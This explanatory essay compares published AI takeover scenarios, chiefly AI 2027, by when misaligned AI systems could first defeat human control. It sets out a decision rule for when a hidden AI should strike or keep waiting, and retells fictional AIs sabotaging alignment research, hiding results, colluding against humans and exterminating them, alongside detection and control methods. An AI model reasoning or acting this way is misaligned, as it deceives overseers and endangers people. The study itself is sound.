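# The decisive moment in published AI scenarios: where each one places it, and which have none

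## What counts as a decisive moment, and how to find one in a scenario

Published scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe, some of them month by month, how the world might move from present systems to ones that outperform people at most work. In many of them, people lose control of the AI systems. The scenarios differ on whether there is a decisive moment, meaning the first time at which AI systems would succeed if they resisted human control. Some center on this moment, some include it without pointing it out, and in others no AI system is ever able to resist successfully.

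Later authors accept, modify or reject a picture from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that also circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines decades in which cars, robots and weapons become safer as their software becomes smarter, and engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a promising general AI in a sandbox (a sealed test environment), finds that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more capable, and lets it out. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Good behaviour before the turn is poor evidence about what comes after it, because a hostile AI that understood its position would pass the same tests as a friendly one.

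Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI that expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals might not care about its own survival. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that engineers trusted the next model more. Another AI might hide nothing for years because it has no plot to hide while it is weak. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy pursues it by being useful, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

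### Four dates

Here, defection means an AI system acting against the people who direct it, openly or covertly, to gain or keep power. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith analysed a similar behaviour, in which problems with a system's objectives lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. Neither idea includes plain error. A trading program that loses money through a bug has not defected, but one that hides the loss to keep its access to the accounts has.

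The decisive defection moment is the first time an attempt to resist human control would succeed. Nobody can observe whether an untried attempt would have succeeded, so a usable definition has to be stated in terms of probability. It also has to distinguish this moment from three other dates that discussions of AI takeover often confuse with it.

- First feasible success is the earliest date at which an attempt would more likely than not succeed, whether or not any system makes one.
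- The attempt date is the date at which AI systems openly resist.
- The point of no return is the date after which people can no longer regain control, whatever they do.
- The recognition date is the date at which people understand that they have lost control.

An invented case shows how many years can separate these moments. Suppose a country lets a family of AI systems run its electricity grid. By 2031 the systems could lock out the human operators whenever they chose, and would probably keep control of the grid. They do nothing, and nobody notices the change. The operators could still remove the systems and run the grid by hand if they acted first and without warning. In 2034 the utility scraps the manual controls and the last engineers who understood them retire. After that, no government order could restore human control. In 2037 the systems refuse an instruction to shut down, which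 officials treat as a software fault until 2038. First feasible success came in 2031, the point of no return in 2034, the attempt in 2037 and recognition in 2038. Dating the loss of control to the refusal would place it three years after the last chance to reverse it.

That order is not fixed either. A system can make its attempt before success is likely, and fail. People can recognise the danger before any open resistance if an investigator discovers covert defection. The point of no return can also pass without any attempt before or after it.

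In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued for separating two of these dates. He argued that planning should focus on the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much, which may come years before any AI holds political power. In the first of his three examples, a superhuman AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it (give it the goals its makers intend) and rival developers are about to release their own. In the second, modest AI systems earn so much money that a slowdown is politically impossible. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

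Kokotajlo's point of no return is looser than the one defined above. In the second example, a government could still switch the systems off if it changed its mind, but it will not. The point after which people cannot change course and the point after which they will not fall on different dates, perhaps decades apart, and a good deal of the disagreement over gradual scenarios comes from this difference. Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose influence over several years, or might already be losing it, in which case any single date is an approximation.

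A similar, more recent definition comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Gruetzemacher (2026) in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. It counts as loss of control any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The point of no return is when recovery goes from extremely costly to impossible. Gruetzemacher adds that people can shift this point. Hardware that demands cryptographic authorisation, or physical power-plant shutdowns that only humans can operate, could keep recovery possible, though extremely costly, where it would otherwise be impossible. So the date of the point of no return depends on how people build their infrastructure as well as on how capable the AI is.

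The decisive moment also depends on what counts as success. An AI that copies itself to a rented server has escaped deletion, but it has not yet defeated anyone. The escape can come much earlier in a scenario than the defeat, so a reader looking for the decisive moment has to ask what the AI would have won at each point.

### Why an AI might act early, or wait

In Bostrom's picture, an AI attempts takeover soon after success becomes possible, or at least not before. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* gives the usual reasons. Below a certain level of capability, an agent does better by trading and cooperating than by using force, and it has reason to look friendly to operators who could shut it down or change its goals. Above that level, it can take what it wants and resist correction. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out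 that this reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that takeover, when it comes, is very easy. Without that assumption, the agent faces a real trade-off between risks.

A simple rule captures the core of the trade-off. It is an illustration made for this text and comes from none of the scenarios. Let success be worth 1 to the system, and let both failure and replacement by another model be worth nothing. An attempt now is then worth p(now), its chance of succeeding. Waiting is worth s × p(later), because the system must first remain in place until later, with chance s, and must then win. It attempts now only when

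p(now) > s × p(later).

A system might have a 0.6 chance of success if it acts today, a 0.8 chance of staying in place if it waits, and a 0.9 chance of success later if it is still in place. Waiting gives it a 0.72 chance overall, so it waits, although an attempt today would probably succeed. First feasible success has already arrived, but no visible event marks it. If the other odds stay the same, the system keeps waiting as long as its chance of staying in place is above two-thirds.

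Now suppose a system has only a 0.1 chance of success today and the same 0.9 chance later, but its developers are about to replace it, so s is also 0.1. Waiting gives it a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of success and acting now gives it 0.10, so it acts now. Nine times in ten, the attempt would fail and people would see a failed rebellion well before first feasible success. If s were only slightly higher, at 0.12, waiting would give the system a 0.108 chance and it would stay quiet.

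*AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives humans the same kind of choice. Chinese intelligence officers think they may be able to steal an American company's model only once. They can take the current model, or wait for a better one and risk a security upgrade that shuts them out. The model they could steal also improves with time, which the simple rule leaves out. The early case appears in the same group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where an AI that expects its developers to detect and stop it begins carrying out an escape plan.

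This result depends heavily on the assumption that replacement is worth nothing to the system. Bostrom's AI that expects a like-minded successor does place some value on being replaced. If replacement is worth r, waiting is worth s × p(later) + (1 − s) × r, and in the second case any r above about 0.011 makes the system wait. A system that cared even slightly about its successor's success would therefore give no early warning of that kind. The value of failure may not be zero either. If a failed attempt led developers to search every later model for the same goals, failure would be worse for the system than quiet replacement, and the system would need better odds before acting.

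The rule also depends on what the system believes, while first feasible success depends on what is actually possible. An AI may attempt a takeover and fail because it is overconfident, or wait years after it could have succeeded because it is timid. Gruetzemacher expects hardened infrastructure and credible containment plans to have some deterrent effect, because they would make an AI less certain of success. That uncertainty would delay attempts, but the defences would delay first feasible success only if they worked.

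### The scenarios and their genres

Eight works supply most of the material for a comparison. They belong to different genres, and a date means something different in each.

- Paul Christiano, "What failure looks like" (2019): a cautionary story in two parts.
- Eric Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019): a model of advanced AI as many task-focused services, known as comprehensive AI services.
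- Andrew Critch, the "Production Web" (2021): a cautionary story about automated companies.
- Jan Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025): a model of declining human influence, written as a warning.
- AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* (2025): a forecast in story form, with two endings.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025): a model of slow adoption, with policy recommendations.
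- AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026): a what-if variation on the 2025 forecast.
- AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026): a recommendation.

The difference is clearest in two scenarios from AI Futures Project. The group said its goal for *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and comments from more than 100 people. It later added that 2027 had been its single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The group calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its central proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026, is to slow research so that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040. A late or absent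 decisive moment in that plan is something the group wants to bring about, so it is not evidence that the group now expects it.

Authors usually say when AI systems make their attempt, but seldom when an attempt could first have succeeded, so the reader has to work backwards to find that date. If the systems openly resist, the reader can ask what they relied on (computing power, weapons, human ignorance) and when they first had enough of it. In a story with no revolt, the reader can pick a date and ask what would happen if the systems refused an order that day. It is a separate question whether even a gradual story must contain a first date on which refusal would work.

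### What a scenario is evidence of

Working backwards in this way shows what an author's assumptions imply, but not how likely the events are. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay from AI Futures Project, makes both points while arguing for testing policies by writing them into stories. Writers must repeatedly ask what happens next and whether every actor is following its own incentives. While drafting their own plan, the group's writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for verifying it did not exist, a gap that an abstract argument for a pause might never have exposed. They then added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story.

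The essay acknowledges drawbacks to writing scenarios. A story follows one path and doesn't show which steps its author is sure of. Writing in detail can make an author more confident without clearing up the confused parts. People also rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and a good scenario makes its events very easy to imagine.

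If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Its ending can still be likely, since other routes may lead to it. Carlsmith's 2021 report instead splits the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. The product was about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, an estimate Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. Readers can dispute each premise separately, but the list includes little about who does what and when.

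Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual scenarios model feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process down, such as political mobilisation against AI. Society in these scenarios slides toward disaster without serious opposition. If that criticism is right, the smoothness of the decline is partly an assumption, and the absence of open conflict in the scenarios is little evidence of whether conflict would occur. Organised resistance could also change the dates, either by postponing the point of no return or by provoking a takeover attempt that would not have happened in a more placid society.

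### Earlier ways of sorting the stories

Researchers began to classify such scenarios systematically around 2020. Their work predates ChatGPT and the 2025 and 2026 scenarios listed above, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but it is still the closest thing to a survey of AI scenarios.

In "Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios" (2021), Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven stories, including both parts of Christiano's, Critch's, and the single superintelligence of Bostrom's book. Three variables distinguished the seven: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what kind of misaligned goals (goals different from what developers intended) the systems pursue. One of several secondary variables, the "irreversibility mechanism", covered when and how a takeover reaches the point of no return. Clarke and Martin reasoned that this point comes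 later when systems must keep the world looking good to people, because deceiving everyone takes more capability than preventing them from taking back control. They found no discrete point of no return in the first part of Christiano's story. They did not separately date the moment when resistance could first have succeeded.

The "Survey on AI existential risk scenarios" (2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among possible causes. The survey went out in August 2020, and 75 researchers (56%) replied. The five named scenarios were a fast takeover by one superintelligence, the two parts of Christiano's story (counted separately), war, and deliberate misuse. Each had a median between 10% and 12.5%, while "other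 scenarios" had a median of 20%. The median respondent's total for the first three, the takeover stories, was 50%.

The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence story, though the organisers cautioned that this might only reflect higher estimates for other scenarios. The probabilities are all conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely one is. Respondents had also all chosen to work on these risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, noted that data were still lacking on which scenarios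 experts find most plausible.

In November 2022, DeepMind's safety team published *Threat Model Literature Review*, which assessed the strengths and weaknesses of the main accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe. The team thought it plausible that training would favour influence-seeking, as in the second part of Christiano's story, but complained that the account was vague about which systems society would automate and how they would go wrong. This vagueness makes it hard to judge how likely the final collapse is. It also makes the collapse hard to date, because first feasible success depends on those details.

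Newer schemes sort mainly by speed, cause and reversibility. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive pathway, which is an abrupt takeover, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger brings an irreversible collapse. The contrast starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's phrase "the decisive moment of human history", which describes the existential catastrophe itself. A decisive moment in the sense of first feasible success is instead a shift in the balance of power, which can happen without any other event. An accumulative story might contain such a shift, and an abrupt takeover might come long after one.

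The International AI Safety Report separates active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes that division but adopts a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That could happen years before any system was able to win a conflict. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) addresses the breadth of such definitions by grading cases on severity and persistence: "deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and "strict" loss, the only grade that resembles a point of no return, is severe and lasting.

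Gruetzemacher sorts cases first by whether recovery is possible and then, among recoverable cases, by whether an adversary is at work. The accidental group, which has no adversary, includes gradual disempowerment and automated systems that interact too fast for anyone to supervise. Because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation for adversarial cases and automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a falling stock market, for accidents. A scenario in which capable systems are only waiting would look like neither an adversarial case nor an accident until the attempt date. In the worked case of the electricity grid, the manual controls had been gone for three years by then.

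## AI 2027's race ending: an AI that could act and keeps waiting

The best-known published story about a waiting AI is the race ending of *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Its AI systems begin working against their developer in September 2027 and attack humanity in mid-2030. For most of that time, they are useful, popular and apparently loyal. Kokotajlo was the lead author, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the group to produce a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario from 2021. The team first wrote the race ending, following what seemed most plausible to them, then wrote a slowdown ending from the same branch point.

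### From the memo to the attack

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. By March 2027 a model called Agent-3 writes code better than any human, and by September its successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of thinking every week.

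Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. AI 2027 summarises Agent-4's drives as doing more AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Agent-4 does most of the work OpenBrain assigns but sabotages a little of the alignment research, and it plans to give the next model Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

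OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4 and finds signs that something is wrong. Worried researchers circulate an internal memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

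In November Agent-4 completes Agent-5, which it has designed around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies inside the company. China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, and the American president refuses. In December leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders start consulting Agent-5 directly, most of them for hours a day. AI 2027 does not give Agent-5 any power to hypnotise people, and says the plot would still work if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

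By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far more capable than the best humans in every field and completely controls OpenBrain's computing power. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, but it is misaligned too, and the two agree to support each other against humans. Each AI persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries then set up special economic zones full of automated factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

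The two governments make peace in 2029 and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It carries out a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, though it is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Consensus-1 keeps building, with human permission, until early 2030, when the factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way, kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

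### The four dates

| Moment | When it falls | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| First feasible success | Between December 2027 and 2029, probably in early 2028 | A coup is possible but risky in December 2027; by 2029 everyone knows that people would lose a fight |
| Point of no return | End of December 2027 | The authors call this probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of control |
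| Attempt date | Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 attacks |
| Recognition date | Mid-2030 | Until the attack, most people think alignment has been solved |

AI 2027 is clear about when Agent-5 attempts a takeover, but not about when an attempt would first have been more likely than not to succeed. It says that in December 2027 Agent-5 "could plausibly launch an overt coup", but also that people could probably still switch it off if they tried. An open coup would give them a strong reason to try, so its chance of success that month was probably below 50%. By mid-2028 officials accept nearly all of Agent-5's recommendations and the system for monitoring it no longer works. The chance of success probably passed 50% between those two dates.

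The point of no return is more puzzling, because people could probably have switched Agent-5 off in December, yet by January they had no plausible chance of control. The change is in the people who would have to shut it down, who now depend on Agent-5 for advice. The means of shutting it down were not destroyed in between, and in August 2027 officials had agreed to have an emergency shutdown system for data centers. The summary page of AI 2027 describes the government as "sufficiently captured by the AI" that a shutdown is very unlikely. That makes December 2027 a point of no return in Kokotajlo's looser sense, the date after which people will not change course. They probably lost the ability to do so some months later, at about the time Agent-5 became able to win an open fight.

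This difference affects Agent-5's choice to wait. People had just lost control, but their position was hopeless only as long as the AI stayed quiet. A failed coup in January 2028 might have given them back control by showing officials what they were dealing with while they could still cut the power.

On either reading, people lose their last chance before the AIs can win with almost no risk of failure, which depends on the robots and weapons of 2028 and 2029. The attack comes two and a half years after December 2027, so a government that waited for open resistance before acting would be that much too late. The committee's vote in October 2027 comes only about two months before the last chance ends.

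The attack also comes from a later system than the one that could have rebelled in 2027. Agent-4 passes its goals to Agent-5, which bargains for them when Consensus-1 is designed. AI 2027 describes the Earth after the attack as Agent-4's version of utopia, covered in laboratories and data centers. The goals that decide the outcome in 2030 were already in place when the researchers wrote their memo.

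### Why it waits

Agent-4 has little reason to take a risk. As long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor. Replacement isn't a threat either, because Agent-4 gets to choose its successor's goals. The collective tries to preserve itself, but individual copies don't care about being shut down, which happens all the time in ordinary research.

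By December 2027 Agent-5 has more to gain from a coup, but it can also work through existing institutions and grow stronger each month without a fight. It is unlikely to lose its position and its odds of success are improving, so under the rule for waiting set out earlier, it does better to delay.

Consensus-1 is the safest of the three and the most patient. AI 2027 says it "waits unusually long (by human standards)" because it cares so much about succeeding reliably and can still improve its odds. If such a system loses almost nothing by waiting, even a rise from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of success could justify another year. It attacks when it runs out of room for factories. With slower growth or more empty land, it would have attacked later, or perhaps never. The date of the attack is therefore very weak evidence of when an attack could first have succeeded.

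DeepCent-2 could have ended the wait early by exposing Agent-5, or by threatening to overtake it and so forcing it to act. AI 2027 removes that danger by having the two AIs reach an agreement. If Agent-5 had doubted that the agreement would hold, waiting would have been risky. The same group's January 2026 scenario covers competing AIs in more detail.

### Warning signs, then quiet

People in the story get their best evidence early. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, though the test doesn't measure whether it would want to. In April Agent-3 flatters its users, covers up failures and, before its honesty training, sometimes invents data. The lies become rarer as training continues, but researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

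The case against Agent-4 in September and October combines several findings:

- When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that the undisturbed model was holding back.
- Probes, which are tools that read a model's internal activity, flag thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Some of these thoughts occur during work that has nothing to do with either subject.
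- The safety team deliberately builds misaligned models and finds that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove the problem.

None of this evidence is conclusive. Probes raise false alarms, and AI models often respond to small changes in ways that nobody can explain. The deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain could miss a hostile AI, but not that Agent-4 is one. They also mean that clean test results would have been weak evidence of safety. The less worried side adds that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it.

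AI 2027's summary page makes the evidence sound stronger than the full scenario does. In the summary, researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them about the results of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. In the full scenario, they have only suspicions when the committee votes, which makes its decision easier to believe. The members have to weigh circumstantial evidence against the prospect of losing a race with China, and since April the company has put the burden of proof on those who want to slow down.

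After the vote, OpenBrain changes Agent-4's written guidelines and retrains it a little. The warning signs go away, but the problem remains. Weaker models still flag some of Agent-4's statements as suspicious, and the alignment team keeps sending memos that nobody acts on. By November, the committee is reassured that nothing bad has happened since its decision. In December, people remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. By 2028, AI safety researchers have become a joke, and some of them admit they were wrong.

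In 2029, people trust the AI a little more with each week that passes without treachery, which is the mistake Bostrom warned against. The visible evidence of danger is strongest in the autumn of 2027, while people can still act on it, and has almost disappeared by the time it is too late to act two years later.

### Objections to the plot

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. All four dates fall in the part they are least sure of, from October 2027 onward. They write that in this part they are guessing the strategy of a system more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

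Speed is the most contested assumption. AI 2027 goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI research runs at about 4 times its normal pace in March, 10 times in June and 50 times in September, and these figures already account for the limited computing power available for experiments. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that the year's progress could be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the roughly three months between the first evidence against Agent-4 and the end of December would become about fifteen. The safety team would have had time for better tests, and a rival two months behind would have been less of a reason to hurry.

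The authors disagree about the speed of AI progress, especially how quickly AI will improve at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In a comparison by AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's lower one increased the time between full coding automation and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August 2026, AI Futures Project also corrected its forecasting model to include the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs. In the same update, Lifland raised the research-taste estimate slightly.

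The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The robot build-up depends on a separate assumption, that the automated economy could double in about a year without outside trade. AI 2027 points to the conversion of factories during the Second World War, and to modern car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. If the build-up took ten years, the AI could not safely act until much later, and people might live longer. A slower build-up would change little about the events of December 2027, though, because people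 lose control through Agent-5's influence on officials, before the robots exist.

Another objection is that a single company dominates the story. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and American companies together have 70%, so OpenBrain's American competitors have half the world's total, yet they hardly matter after that. AI 2027 again explains this by the speed of research. It puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind, and in July the trailing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress in methods. If AI sped up research much less, the others would stay close, and some of them might have models able to check OpenBrain's.

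The second superintelligence in AI 2027 doesn't protect people, because it sides with the first. Having more competitors might protect them, since two systems can probably reach a secret agreement more easily than six, any of which might gain by exposing the rest. The story has only two partly because China merges its leading AI researchers into one project, starting in mid-2026. AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that this merger had apparently not happened.

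The plot also depends on hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 acting as one. If a single copy had honestly described the plan to the researchers, they would have had the proof they lacked. AI 2027 answers that OpenBrain trains the copies together in huge virtual companies, where they succeed or fail as a group, and that such a group would come to seek influence for the same reasons human organisations do. It does not assume this of every model, since large organisations of Agent-2 copies don't work very well. By November, Agent-5's copies share a common memory and form what AI 2027 calls a near-perfect hive mind.

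The training explains why copies would cooperate on their assigned work, but it gives less reason to think they would all keep the same secret. In this story, the AI can wait with little risk because they all do. If each copy had even a small chance of telling the researchers, every extra month would add to the risk of exposure, and the AI would have to act sooner or give up its plan.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's models stop thinking in written English in March 2027 and start using an internal code that people cannot follow. The scenario concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

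### The authors' changing timelines

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence, not their median. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, that median had moved to 2028.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

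| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The delay came partly from a new forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario, largely because it forecast less help from AI in research before that point. Several newspapers then compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

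In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median forecasts for general intelligence about a year and a half earlier, after coding agents improved faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers, was now mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update changed the forecasts only slightly and put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

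A bigger change came on 10 November 2026. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

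In *AI 2027* that milestone falls in August 2027, just before Agent-4 appears, so the new forecast puts the AI research abilities behind the crisis roughly back on the scenario's original schedule. The forecast covers only when the capability arrives, not whether such an AI would be misaligned or how a committee would vote. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

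## Scenarios in which people act first: shutdown, bargaining and delay

AI Futures Project has published three scenarios in which people act against dangerous AI before it can win. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people shut down the misaligned Agent-4. In a variation from January 2026, Agent-4 escapes the shutdown and people have to bargain with it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until they can trust it. All three scenarios still contain a date on which AI systems become able to win. People have more say over which systems those are, and under Plan A they also choose the date.

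### The slowdown ending

In AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the evidence against Agent-4 is the same as in the race ending, but the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that the copies share, so half a million of them have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. Copies that have lied to the researchers must keep up their stories without consulting one another. The alignment team collects the lies and uses them to train a lie detector.

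OpenBrain gets its proof by having several dozen outside researchers question Agent-4. They take saved versions from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its interpretability research. All the versions claim that the methods are too complicated for people to understand, but their answers contradict each other when the researchers press for details. Agent-4 had in fact mostly worked out how to read the inside of an AI model, and was hiding the results because it wanted to use them to give its own goals to its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

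Isolated copies of Agent-4 can't agree on the details of a lie, so they can no longer keep the secret that Agent-4 keeps in the race ending.

OpenBrain then builds a series of models whose reasoning can be checked, either by people or by an AI they already trust.

| Model | Date | Speed-up of AI research | Goals | Who can follow its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 70 times | Misaligned | No person |
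| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 times | Misaligned | People |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Not given | Aligned | People |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Probably aligned | Safer-2 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | Aligned, though the researchers can't be sure | Earlier AIs in the series |

Safer-1 gets much the same training as Agent-4, so it is also misaligned. But it thinks in English, and OpenBrain doesn't train those thoughts to look nice, so any serious plotting would be visible in them. Researchers try different training methods on it and read its thoughts to see which of the intended goals it has adopted. This process leads to Safer-2, which has the right goals.

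OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 DeepCent's models are about as capable as its own. The president compensates by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share, and it slowly pulls ahead again.

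Safer-4 is a superintelligence that the human researchers can't keep up with, and AIs wrote most of the tests and argument for its safety. If it were misaligned, people would have no way of knowing until it was too late. First feasible success therefore comes in the spring or summer of 2028, once Safer-4 is advising the government and designing its robots. In the race ending it probably comes in early 2028, so the slowdown delays it by only a few months. People use those months to replace the AI that would have been able to take over with one that has no goal of doing so.

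The essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes a trust handoff, when people come to depend on AIs being aligned, from a decision handoff, when AIs start making the big decisions. In the slowdown ending, people make the trust handoff in 2028 but hold back from the decision handoff.

Chinese leaders fare much worse. By June 2028 their AI, DeepCent-2, advises the government and is part of the armed forces. American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. The Chinese run the tests on their own machines and DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suspect that it interfered with the results. In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which it would betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 agrees and reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty. The two AIs design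 a third, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and their private deal. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows. The leaders realize only then that their AI has betrayed them, about two years after it made the deal.

### Who holds power afterwards

In America, decisive power passes to the Oversight Committee, a group of ten to twenty people split about evenly between technology executives and government officials, including the president. The committee decides the AIs' goals, and by the end of the story the AIs run much of the economy and the armed forces. The summary page of AI 2027 titles this part "OpenBrain Committee takeover". Safer-4 is doing what the people who direct it want, so no AI has defected.

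The committee does limit its own power. The full committee must approve any change to the AIs' written guidelines, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard for members to plot in secret. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties the same access to AI advice.

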